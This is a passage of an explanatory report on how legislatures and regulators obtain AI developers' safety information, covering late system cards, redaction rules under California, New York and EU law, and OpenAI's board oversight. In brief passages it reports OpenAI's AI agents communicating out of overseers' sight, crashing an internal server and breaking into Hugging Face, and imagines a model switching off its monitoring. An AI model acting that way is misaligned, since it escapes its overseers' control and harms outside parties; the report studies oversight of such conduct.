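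White's letter also pointed out that Amodei had just proposed principles for AI legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement so that humans stay involved in AI development. To write such a law, legislators would have to decide what to measure, how accurate the measurement is and where to set the limit. METR's public evidence gives them a benchmark ratio that ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. The material Anthropic declined to show includes intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress, which might well help legislators make these decisions.

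### What a select committee can compel

Byrne has made an informal request, as committees nearly always do first. The standing orders of the House of Commons also allow its departmental select committees to formally send for "persons, papers and records", from private companies as well as public bodies. If someone disobeys a formal order, the committee can't punish them itself. It has to report the matter to the whole House, which can treat the refusal as a contempt.

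This threat is much weaker in practice than in theory. The Commons has not fined anyone since 1666 and last imprisoned an outsider in the nineteenth century, and lawyers doubt that it could safely do either today. In 2019 MPs formally admonished Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign, for refusing to give evidence to a committee, and a few months later he became the prime minister's chief adviser. In 2022 the Committee of Privileges recommended that Parliament make it a criminal offence to ignore a summons without a reasonable excuse, because it thought the existing sanctions too uncertain.

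A foreign company is even harder to compel, because Parliament has no practical way to enforce an order against someone in San Francisco. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly declined to appear before the Commons committee investigating disinformation, and suffered only bad publicity. White works for Anthropic's British operation, so the committee could summon her. But she may not have the unredacted report, and the committee probably could not make her obtain it from the parent company.

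The same 2018 inquiry also produced the best-known exception. Six4Three, a small American software company, was suing Facebook in California and had obtained internal Facebook documents through the lawsuit. The court had sealed them. In November Six4Three's founder, Ted Kramer, came to London on business, and the committee's chair, Damian Collins, learned of the visit. The committee ordered Kramer to hand over the documents. When he didn't comply, the Serjeant at Arms, the official who enforces the House's orders, had him escorted to Parliament, where MPs warned him that he could be fined or even imprisoned. Kramer gave up the documents. Facebook asked the committee to return them unread, but on 5 December the committee published about 250 pages.

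The precedent is of limited use to Byrne. Collins succeeded because someone with access to the papers was in London and belonged to a company that was Facebook's opponent in court. The closest equivalent would be a METR researcher passing through Heathrow with the full assessment on a laptop. Seizing it might well work, but every AI developer would learn that giving confidential information to an evaluator means giving it to any parliament the evaluator's staff might visit, and developers would share less.

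The episode is also Anthropic's best argument against the second request. Collins's committee published documents that a court had ordered the parties to keep secret. Parliamentary privilege protected the committee from being sued, and it would protect Byrne's committee too. A committee can take evidence in private, and the House can punish a member who leaks it, but the committee may later vote to publish it. A company that hands over a document in confidence therefore has to trust the committee not to publish it, and a general election could change who sits on the committee.

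None of this justifies withholding the whole report from the committee. Anthropic could let a few MPs and a specialist adviser read it at its London office, without taking copies. It could leave out the technical details of algorithms, which the committee hardly needs, and include the forecasts and the analysis of bottlenecks, which bear directly on how long Parliament has to act. The committee would need the adviser because even METR's researchers found the evidence hard to interpret. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that White praised in her letter for its work with Anthropic, has people who could advise the committee, if the MPs were willing to rely on part of the government they scrutinise.

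### A subpoena from Congress

The United States Congress would not have the problem of distance, because Anthropic and METR are both in California. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at the magazine The Argument, called on it to subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz supported her and thought that Congress should ask for the full report along with everything else that the company and Amodei know about the subject. (He was otherwise fairly relaxed about the redactions. He would have liked fewer, but accepted them if they were the price of getting a report at all.)

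Committees of both chambers of Congress can issue subpoenas, which are orders to testify or produce documents. The Supreme Court confirmed in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) that Congress may compel private citizens to provide information it needs for making laws. Information about the pace of AI research would easily qualify, given how many AI bills are before Congress. Trade secrecy alone is not a ground for refusing, though committees often negotiate over how to store and use sensitive material. Defying a subpoena is a crime that carries up to a year in prison, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, served four months for it in 2024.

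Anthropic would have the same worry about confidentiality with Congress as with Parliament. The Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in its proceedings, so a member who read out a passage of the report at a hearing would face at most discipline from colleagues. Congress would also face an obstacle to enforcement that Byrne doesn't. It can vote to hold a company's executives in contempt, but the Justice Department normally decides whether to prosecute them, and the department answers to an administration that, as Chan and Huamani note, has encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

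## System cards that came late or not at all, and boards that were not told

Liam Byrne's committee could ask Anthropic for specific evidence because METR had published a table of what it had seen but could not discuss. Overseers have no such list when a developer publishes nothing. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without any safety document. It said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

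### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the word "experimental"

At the White House in 2023, Google pledged to publish a safety report on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). In May 2024 it also signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories agreed to assess risks before deploying a model and to tell the public how they did so, except for dangerous or commercially sensitive details. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part.

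The dispute over Gemini lasted five months:

- 25 March: Google released the model as "experimental", and within days gave it to all its free users.
- 2 April: a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".
- 3 April: Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said there was no report because the release was experimental.
- 16 April: Google published a short model card, which did not mention outside testers.
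- 28 April: Google added results on dangerous capabilities and a mention of outside testers, without naming them.
- Late June: Google published a longer technical report.
- 29 August: 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK.

According to TIME, Doshi argued that Google uses experimental releases to test a model in a limited way and improve it, and publishes the card at the production launch. That policy would be fair for a trial with a few thousand users, but Google had hundreds of millions of free users. The label was also fairly arbitrary. Google called the model "Preview" in its April card, then renamed it "Experimental (03-25)" in May.

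Whether the report was late depends on what "deploying" means, which the Seoul commitments don't define. If it means launching the finished product, Google didn't owe the public a report until June. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) argued that a model is deployed once anyone on the internet can use it, so the report was due on 25 March. This reading is much closer to ordinary usage, and the risk to the public begins once people can use the model.

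Google's silence about outside testers is harder to defend, because the objection to it doesn't depend on that definition. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* calls the late report a breach of the spirit of one commitment, and the refusal to say whether governments took part in testing an explicit breach of another. Even an answer that no government had taken part would have met the second commitment.

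Google's eventual answer was selective. In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, Nolan (2025) reports that the company told Fortune that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, undergo checks "as part of our development process", including by the UK AI Security Institute. Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 with the institute only after releasing it, though readers of the Fortune statement would naturally have assumed that the institute tested it before release. Google also finally named three of its other testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

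Google was not the worst offender. Meta's card for Llama 4 gave about as little detail as Google's, and PauseAI UK's director said the group had focused on Google because DeepMind, its AI division, is based in London.

### "Frontier" and "release"

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and published no system card for it. A spokesperson said the model was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) gave the reasoning that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. OpenAI released those models two days after GPT-4.1.

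The Seoul commitments define "frontier AI" as models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under this relative definition, a company can take a model out of scope by releasing a better one, even though the first model is no less dangerous. OpenAI had advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose tests had found some risks below the company's danger thresholds. Without a system card, outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed any of those thresholds.

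OpenAI could reply that a weaker model adds little risk if everyone can already use a stronger one that OpenAI has tested. This is reasonable for capability, but the weaker model can have different safeguards, and its training can make it behave worse.

OpenAI's own practice was inconsistent too. In February it had published the *GPT-4.5 System Card*, even though it described the model as a research preview and, in the first version of the card, as "not a frontier model", a phrase it soon deleted. GPT-4.1 scored 54.6% on a benchmark of real software repairs, compared with 38.0% for GPT-4.5, though GPT-4.5 did better on hard science questions. The coding scores gave anyone worried about cyberattacks at least as much reason to want a card for GPT-4.1.

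xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had neither excuse when it released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, because it presented the model as its best and sold it to the public. It had also signed the Seoul commitments. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that month that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but xAI didn't publish the results. On 29 August TIME reported that there was still no safety report. The card that xAI eventually published carries the date 20 August, so either TIME missed it or xAI put it online later than the date suggests.

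The dispute over Grok 4 is about whether a promise to report on a model means reporting when it is released. The Seoul commitments set no deadline, so xAI could say it honoured them by publishing a system card six weeks after release. But anyone deciding in July whether to rely on the model had to do so without the card.

All three companies now publish more, and new legal duties probably explain part of the improvement. OpenAI wrote a system card addendum even for GPT-5.1, a minor update, and added tests on mental health and emotional reliance. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use, loss of control and dangerous capabilities such as hacking.

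Google's record is more uneven. It issued a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), but for the next version a reviewer, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, found only a quick summary of the same kind of tests. On 30 September 2026, Google gave Gemini 4 Argon first to a small group of cybersecurity partners, according to Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*. Such a limited release is much closer to what "experimental" ought to mean. Google's public account of the model's safety, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), followed on 13 October. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), also from Google, has sections on independent external testing, which the first Gemini 2.5 card lacked.

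### Comparing two versions of a Google card

Outsiders can detect some omissions by comparing a card with its later versions and with the tests promised in the developer's safety framework, and by asking evaluators what they submitted. Versions of the Gemini 2.5 Pro card can be compared this way, for example, but Google replaced each one at the same web address, so PauseAI had to cite the early ones from the Internet Archive.

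Google's framework covered four dangers at the time: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, and models that deceive their overseers. For each, it set critical levels, at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards, and lower alert thresholds as early warnings. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (16 April 2025) listed the framework's tests among those held "prior to release", but gave no results for any of the four dangers. It said the model's main safety limitations were refusing too often and a tone that could be "preachy".

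In Google's updated *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) of 9 May, it reported on all four. The model had reached no critical level, but it had passed the alert threshold for helping with major cyberattacks. Google thought that a revision within months might reach the critical level itself, and was speeding up its safeguards. This result was clearly material, and a reader of the April card could not have guessed it. (In May, Google still named refusals and tone as the main limitations.)

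If the April card was accurate, Google had the cyber result before 25 March and withheld it for about a month. But Google may not have had the result by then. Its spokesperson mentioned two kinds of testing before release in the 2 April statement to Fortune, and neither was the framework's tests. By May, Google had dropped the words "prior to release" and moved the framework's tests out of the list. It also said that tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level.

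So Google may have released the model on the strength of its predecessor's results and finished the tests afterwards. In April, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, had raised the possibility that testing was incomplete. Relying on the predecessor's results would fit Google's method of setting alert thresholds low enough to give warning before the next round of testing. The wording of two cards can't settle this, but an overseer could ask Google on what date it learned that the model had passed the threshold.

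The ordinary safety scores changed as well. Both cards compare the same model with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. A negative safety score means fewer violations, and a positive score for tone or instruction following means an improvement.

| Test | Card of 16 April | Card of 9 May |
|---|---|---|
| Text safety | −3.6% | −7.0% |
| Multilingual safety | −2.1% | −2.14% |
| Image safety | −4.2% | −0.8% |
| Tone of refusals | +5.7% | +5.7% |
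| Following instructions safely | +12.6% | +4.3% |

Google warned that it had improved its tests and that readers could not directly compare the results with earlier cards, but it did not print the old figures beside the new ones. Anyone who saw only the May card would not know that the reported gain in image safety had shrunk by four fifths. The gain in text safety nearly doubled, though, so Google does not seem to have revised the tests just to make the model look better.

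There is a smaller gap between the May card and the framework. The framework covers chemical weapons, but Google's own experts made no open-ended assessment of chemical risks. Its outside testers did cover chemistry, but Google reported only its internal tests, so the card contains multiple-choice scores on chemistry and no expert judgement. Google was also less certain in the text than in its summary table about whether the model could greatly accelerate AI research. It wrote "Likely no" in the text, because it had no dedicated tests yet, and "not reached" in the table.

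Page counts are a cruder check. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted eight pages on frontier risks and half a page on external evaluations in Google's 17-page card, but Google reported none of its outside testers' findings.

Evaluators can sometimes fill such gaps. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, an AI-assisted compilation by miclchen, compares what developers and evaluators have said about access. OpenAI's card listed 15 days for METR's work on o3 and o4-mini, while METR reported three weeks. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 listed the dates on which Apollo Research received two versions of the model, but not how long Apollo had to test them. The first version arrived 12 days before the launch, but Apollo has indicated that it had less time than this suggests. Anthropic did disclose that Apollo had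 declined to give a formal assessment because the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

An overseer should ask evaluators which version they tested, when they received it, what they submitted, and what the developer left out of the system card. An evaluator may have signed an agreement that prevents it from answering, so a refusal to comment proves little. But outsiders can't ask until they know who the evaluators are, and Google did not disclose that for five months.

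### What OpenAI's board was told

Outsiders can't make these comparisons for what executives tell a board, because companies rarely publish board papers. Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's board comes from former directors, journalists and a lawsuit.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being consistently candid with it, but he returned within five days. Helen Toner, a director who had voted for the dismissal, said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so directors could not tell how well these worked or what to change.

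The journalist Keach Hagey describes two cases in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Altman. Altman told OpenAI's directors that a safety board shared with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the documents, she found that it had approved only one. Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. The directors found out from an employee, who stopped one of them after a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had mentioned the test.

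Altman said he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection. Bret Taylor, by then the board's chair, replied that the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed the dismissal and concluded that concerns about product safety or security were not the reason for it. This doesn't answer Toner's charge, because a board can dismiss someone after inaccurate reports about safety cause it to lose trust in them. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't check what the lawyers found about her claims.

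OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee now has the power to halt a release. In testimony on 12 May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against the company, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, said it had formally requested a delay twice, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical report by two advocacy groups, quotes the testimony. The committee evidently has some influence and can get more information than management first sends it, but it has to know about a problem before it can ask for more.

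Events that summer gave critics reason to doubt that it would. OpenAI's researchers later said that its AI agents had been communicating on an internal message board since 12 May, the day Kolter testified. A team noticed the messages that month but did not understand their significance. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a test and advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents later broke into Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain points out that the public does not know whether the committee heard about the earlier failures.

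The committee could have missed all this without anyone hiding it. Staff who think an anomaly is harmless won't report it to a board committee, and OpenAI's monitors of its models' reasoning were not running on these tests. A committee of part-time directors would need its own investigators to find such problems. The critics found no public evidence that it has any dedicated staff.

Taylor testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit that oversees it a "grantmaking organization". Taylor was answering a question about research staff and may not have meant to deny the nonprofit's duty of oversight. But the committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, and in September Kolter was still the only member of that board who was not also on the company's board.

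Transluce has agreed to give the committee its unredacted findings, so the committee will have some evidence not prepared by management. But Transluce's short pilot doesn't cover security failures like those that preceded the attack on Hugging Face.

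## What the law lets developers redact: California, New York and the European Union

Google and OpenAI would struggle to repeat their 2025 excuses in California today. Since 1 January 2026, the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has required developers to publish a transparency report by the day they deploy a new frontier model. Deploying means making the model available to outsiders for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Google could hardly claim that exception for a model it gave to all its free users. The Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a company can't take a model out of scope by releasing a better one two days later. A company can still avoid the Act by training efficiently enough to stay below that threshold, however capable the model is.

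The same Act gives developers a right to redact what they publish. New York has copied that right into a law that takes effect in 2027. The European Union requires developers to publish less, but its regulator receives far more of the original text.

### What California lets developers remove

*California SB 53* (2025), whose enacted text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, lets developers redact only what is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

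This list omits some common reasons for secrecy, so a developer can't redact a passage because it is embarrassing or might lead to a lawsuit. The Act also lists cybersecurity and public safety separately, so a developer that described its justification accurately would have to distinguish them, as METR wanted Anthropic to do in its Opus 4.6 report.

The Act doesn't define a trade secret. California's general trade secret law covers information that has economic value because others don't know it, and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. Training methods easily qualify, but a bad test result is less certain to, since disclosing it might hurt the company's reputation without helping a rival.

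A bigger weakness is that the Act requires only summaries of test results. A large developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that writes only that its model stayed below the company's threshold for biological risk has redacted nothing, so the redaction rule does not require it to describe what it left out or to keep the original. The rule is therefore hardest on the companies that disclose most, because a developer that publishes a long report with a few redactions has to justify each one.

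The Act limits this somewhat by banning "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban doesn't apply to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances. The Act doesn't mention omissions or define "materially", though securities law has a settled test for it.

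Even so, an omission can make a true statement misleading. If a summary says that a model gave novices no significant help in two biological tests, but leaves out a third test in which it gave them significant help, a court could easily find the summary misleading. Anthropic's public statement in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research would be a harder case, because the company could reply that it had honestly given its best estimate.

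Only the attorney general can sue over violations, and only large developers face penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill's amendments, lawmakers had cut the maximum from $10 million. An unnecessary redaction could bring a penalty, because the Act punishes failure to publish a "compliant document", but the attorney general would first have to find out what the developer had redacted.

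### Who can demand the original in California

SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted text but names no one who is entitled to read it. The Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receives reports of serious incidents and some confidential summaries, but the Act gives it no power to request the underlying documents.

The attorney general is in a stronger position to obtain the redacted text. In a lawsuit, the developer would have to produce it as evidence. Before suing, the attorney general can probably subpoena it under a general California law that lets heads of state departments investigate matters within their jurisdiction. Courts have read such powers broadly and allow an agency to investigate merely to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law. The attorney general could therefore demand the text because a redaction looks unnecessary, a public statement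 looks misleading, or the developer may have ignored its own framework. A committee of the state legislature can also issue subpoenas, though SB 53 adds nothing to that power.

Employees may also bring the passage to the attorney general. A developer can't use a contract or a threat to stop a "covered employee" from reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Lawmakers removed contractors from it, according to the legislature's analysis. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic is not an Anthropic employee, so they would probably not have the same protection.

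SB 53 goes further than most rules in regulating models that a company uses only internally. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. Lawmakers removed these assessments from public disclosure and made the summaries confidential in the same late amendments that reduced the penalties.

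The office must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and nobody can obtain them through a public-records request. The Act expressly allows the office and the attorney general to share incident reports and employees' complaints with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but it doesn't mention the summaries. A state senator would have no clear way to find out what Anthropic had said about an unreleased model. The office's annual reports, which begin in 2027, will cover incidents only in anonymous and aggregated form. So few developers are above the revenue threshold that the office may not be able to say much without identifying one of them.

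### The access that New York removed

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally let officials request a less redacted safety protocol than the public saw, which California's law didn't. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the version the legislature first passed. A developer had to publish its safety and security protocol, a document much like a safety framework. It could redact the public copy to protect public safety, trade secrets, the privacy of employees or customers, or information already protected by law. But if the attorney general or the state's homeland security division asked, the developer had to show them the protocol "with redactions only to the extent required by federal law".

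This was a sensible rule because it kept trade secrets from the public but let officials see them without having to suspect a violation or give a reason.

This right covered the protocol, which describes how a developer will test its models, but not the test results. The developer also had to record its tests and results in enough detail for someone else to repeat them, and keep the records for five years after it stopped deploying the model. But the bill gave officials no express right to read those records, so they might have had to go to court to get the results.

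Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed the replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Its paragraph on redaction matches California's almost word for word, and officials no longer have a right to the unredacted original.

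| | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' access to the original | On request, with cuts only where federal law requires them | No express right |
| Publication of test results | Not required | Summaries |
| Records of tests | Detailed enough to repeat the test | No specific duty |
| Misleading omissions | Banned if the developer knows of them | Not mentioned |
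| Risk from internal use | No regular report | Confidential summary, normally every three months |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the amendments lowered the penalties, with the higher penalty applying to violations after the first. The amendments also removed a ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

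Not every change favoured developers. The public gets summaries of test results, and the state gets regular information about internal models. The first version prohibited only *knowing* deception. Under the amended version, a careless misleading statement can also be a violation, because a developer must show both good faith and reasonableness to be excused.

New York is also stricter than California in several ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days. They need a new state office's agreement before they replace the three-monthly summaries with another schedule, and the office may pass the summaries to other government bodies. (The clause exempting those summaries from public-records requests cites the wrong section of the Act. A court would probably read it as lawmakers intended, and New York's records law protects trade secrets anyway.)

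The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office can make rules, and the Act suggests that it might require developers to submit their frameworks. Requiring unredacted frameworks would restore most of what the amendments removed, although a developer could object that lawmakers had only just removed it.

The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Some lawmakers already want to go further, and a bill on outside verification of developers' compliance went to a Senate committee on 15 May (FastDemocracy, *S 10373*, 2026).

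### What the European AI Office receives

European law prioritizes disclosure to the regulator over disclosure to the public. The EU's AI Act has applied to the most advanced general-purpose models since August 2025, and developers can use a voluntary code to show that they comply. Most of the relevant companies have signed the code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Meta declined to sign in July 2025 but must still comply with the Act.

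The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires a company to give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report must be "without redactions, unless they are required by national security laws". The company must also give the AI Office unredacted access to its safety framework within five business days of approving that framework.

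A Model Report contains much more than a typical system card. The company must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include all test results relevant to the most serious risks, compare scores across versions of the model, and supply at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

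Random selection prevents the company from choosing only reassuring examples, but five runs can easily miss rare behavior. If a model switched off its monitoring in three of forty runs, five random runs would have about a 34% chance of including at least one of the three. Twenty runs would have about an 88% chance. The AI Office may ask for more samples, and the company must separately provide any run that materially affects how someone would understand the risk.

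The report must also cover the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months and new ways of improving models, such as an architecture that makes much better use of computing power. This overlaps with what Anthropic declined to show Liam Byrne's committee. Anthropic signed the Code in 2025, so officials in Brussels should be receiving some information of a kind British MPs can't get.

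The Code does let companies withhold some things from the AI Office, or delay them:

- A company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, if the Office thinks it is acting in good faith and has received an interim report.
- A company includes outside evaluators' reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A secrecy agreement could therefore keep an evaluator's findings out, although the developer is usually the party that the agreement protects and could waive it.
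- The national security exception covers any such law that binds the company, so for an American developer the US government could decide what a European regulator may read. This is most likely for tests involving nuclear weapons, since US law treats much of that information as secret from the moment someone creates it.

A company must deliver a report once it puts a model on the market, so a model used only inside the company doesn't need a report of its own. California, by contrast, requires at least a summary of the risk from such a model.

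Under the Code, the public gets much less. Companies publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and they may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, a broader category than "trade secrets". The Code doesn't require companies to mark what they have removed, so readers may not know that a passage is missing. In the same company's Californian report, they would see the cut and a reason for it.

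### Secrecy at the AI Office and the power to ask for more

Developers can give the AI Office this much information because the Office must keep it confidential. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* reproduces the AI Act's duty of confidentiality, which covers trade secrets, source code and security matters. Officials may request only data that is "strictly necessary", and must delete it once they no longer need it. They may share confidential information with regulators in other countries that have agreed to protect it.

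A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies, because the Act never defines "strictly necessary" and a company can often block a regulator merely by asserting that information is confidential. The worry has some basis, since officials have to justify a request before they know what it will produce. But the officials' duty of secrecy also weakens a company's case for withholding information, because it protects any trade secret the company hands over.

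Since 2 August 2026, the Act has also given the European Commission powers over general-purpose models. Under Article 91, the Commission may request the documents that the Act requires developers to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It must state a legal basis and a purpose, and the company must then supply what the Commission asked for.

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to test a model if the documents are not enough or if officials want to investigate a serious risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing and request access to the model, including its source code. Stan (2026) adds, in the headline summary of *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, that the Commission can evaluate a model before its release. Officials who doubt a developer's account of a test can therefore run another one, whereas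 officials cannot demand another test under SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

The penalties are also much larger than in the American states. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission can impose a fine if the company intentionally or negligently supplied "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in reply to a request. The word "incomplete" matters most here, because selective disclosure usually involves true statements that leave something out. Once the Commission has asked a specific question, it can fine a company for an incomplete answer even if nothing in the answer is false.

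These rules do not give anyone else access to the material. Members of the European Parliament have no right under the AI Act to read Model Reports. Anyone may ask the Commission for a document under the EU's general law on access to documents, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

### One test result under three laws

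The differences are easier to see in a single invented passage. Biological uplift is the extra help that a model gives someone who is trying to do dangerous biological work. Suppose a developer's internal record of an uplift test reads as follows:

> Novices with the model completed 61% of the steps in a harmless substitute for a dangerous procedure, compared with 38% for novices with only the internet. Before we trained the model to correct its own failed laboratory plans, novices using it completed 44%.

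The model adds 23 percentage points, and the training method accounts for 17 of them. The scores are important for judging the risk, while the method would interest competitors and perhaps someone who wants to build a more dangerous model.

| Reader | California | New York from 2027 | European Union, under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | A summary of the result, probably without the method | The same | A summary if one is necessary, perhaps with unmarked cuts |
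| Specialist agency | No more than the public | The same, unless it makes a new rule | All three scores, and the method in outline |
| Enforcer | The whole passage, if the attorney general obtains it | The same | More detail on the method, if the Commission requests it |
| Legislature | The whole passage, if it issues a subpoena | The same | No right under the AI Act |

In California the developer's easiest choice is to leave the passage out of its public report and write one sentence about the result. If it publishes the passage with the method blacked out, it must add a note such as "training method, trade secret". If it also wanted to remove the scores on public safety grounds, it would have trouble showing that this was necessary, since an attacker can't learn how to do anything from a percentage.

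Under the first version of the RAISE Act, New York officials could have read the full testing procedure on request, but they might not have seen the scores. The public would have had no right to even a summary of the scores.

The AI Office in Brussels would see all three scores because the company has to compare versions of the model. It would receive only a general description of the training method, but this is most of what it needs. The important fact for a regulator is that one kind of training produced most of the uplift, because the company could use more of it on the next model. The Office could ask for more detail if it needed it to judge that risk. Of the three regimes, the EU's comes closest to giving an overseer the finding while limiting how many people learn the details of the method.

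### Enforcement and disputes in 2026

The AI Office began using its new powers within weeks. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) says the Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September and says the requests went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, security and copyright.

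Each was titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request but may not give false answers. Article 91 is stricter because it says the provider "shall supply" the information.

The Commission also put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic after incidents involving their models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told developers on 11 September to get their advanced models under control. He said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned both companies about safety incidents.

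Confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well this is working. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who had helped guide the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Under the Code, a company must tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. Benifei's complaint suggests that OpenAI did not do so, but a member of Parliament would not necessarily have seen a confidential report to the Office.

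People outside the Commission can now alert it through a tool for public complaints, another for companies that build on general-purpose models, and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel could be the most useful against selective disclosure, since an employee can tell the Office which document to request.

The Office also needs staff with the time and skill to spot problems in the reports it receives, even when those reports are unredacted. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of that part of the Code wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and urged the Commission to change how it recruits technical experts.

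An early dispute over California's SB 53 concerned the wording of a public document. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The group said OpenAI had left out safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and said the wording was ambiguous.

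The Midas Project could make this accusation because the framework and the system card were both public. But the proof of an improper redaction would be in the redacted text, and the attorney general would have to decide that the redaction was worth investigating. METR's published opinions on Anthropic's redactions are therefore useful to an enforcer as well as to the public. If an evaluator reported that a redaction was material and that the stated reason didn't justify it, the attorney general would have a good reason to ask for the unredacted document.

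### What Congress might change

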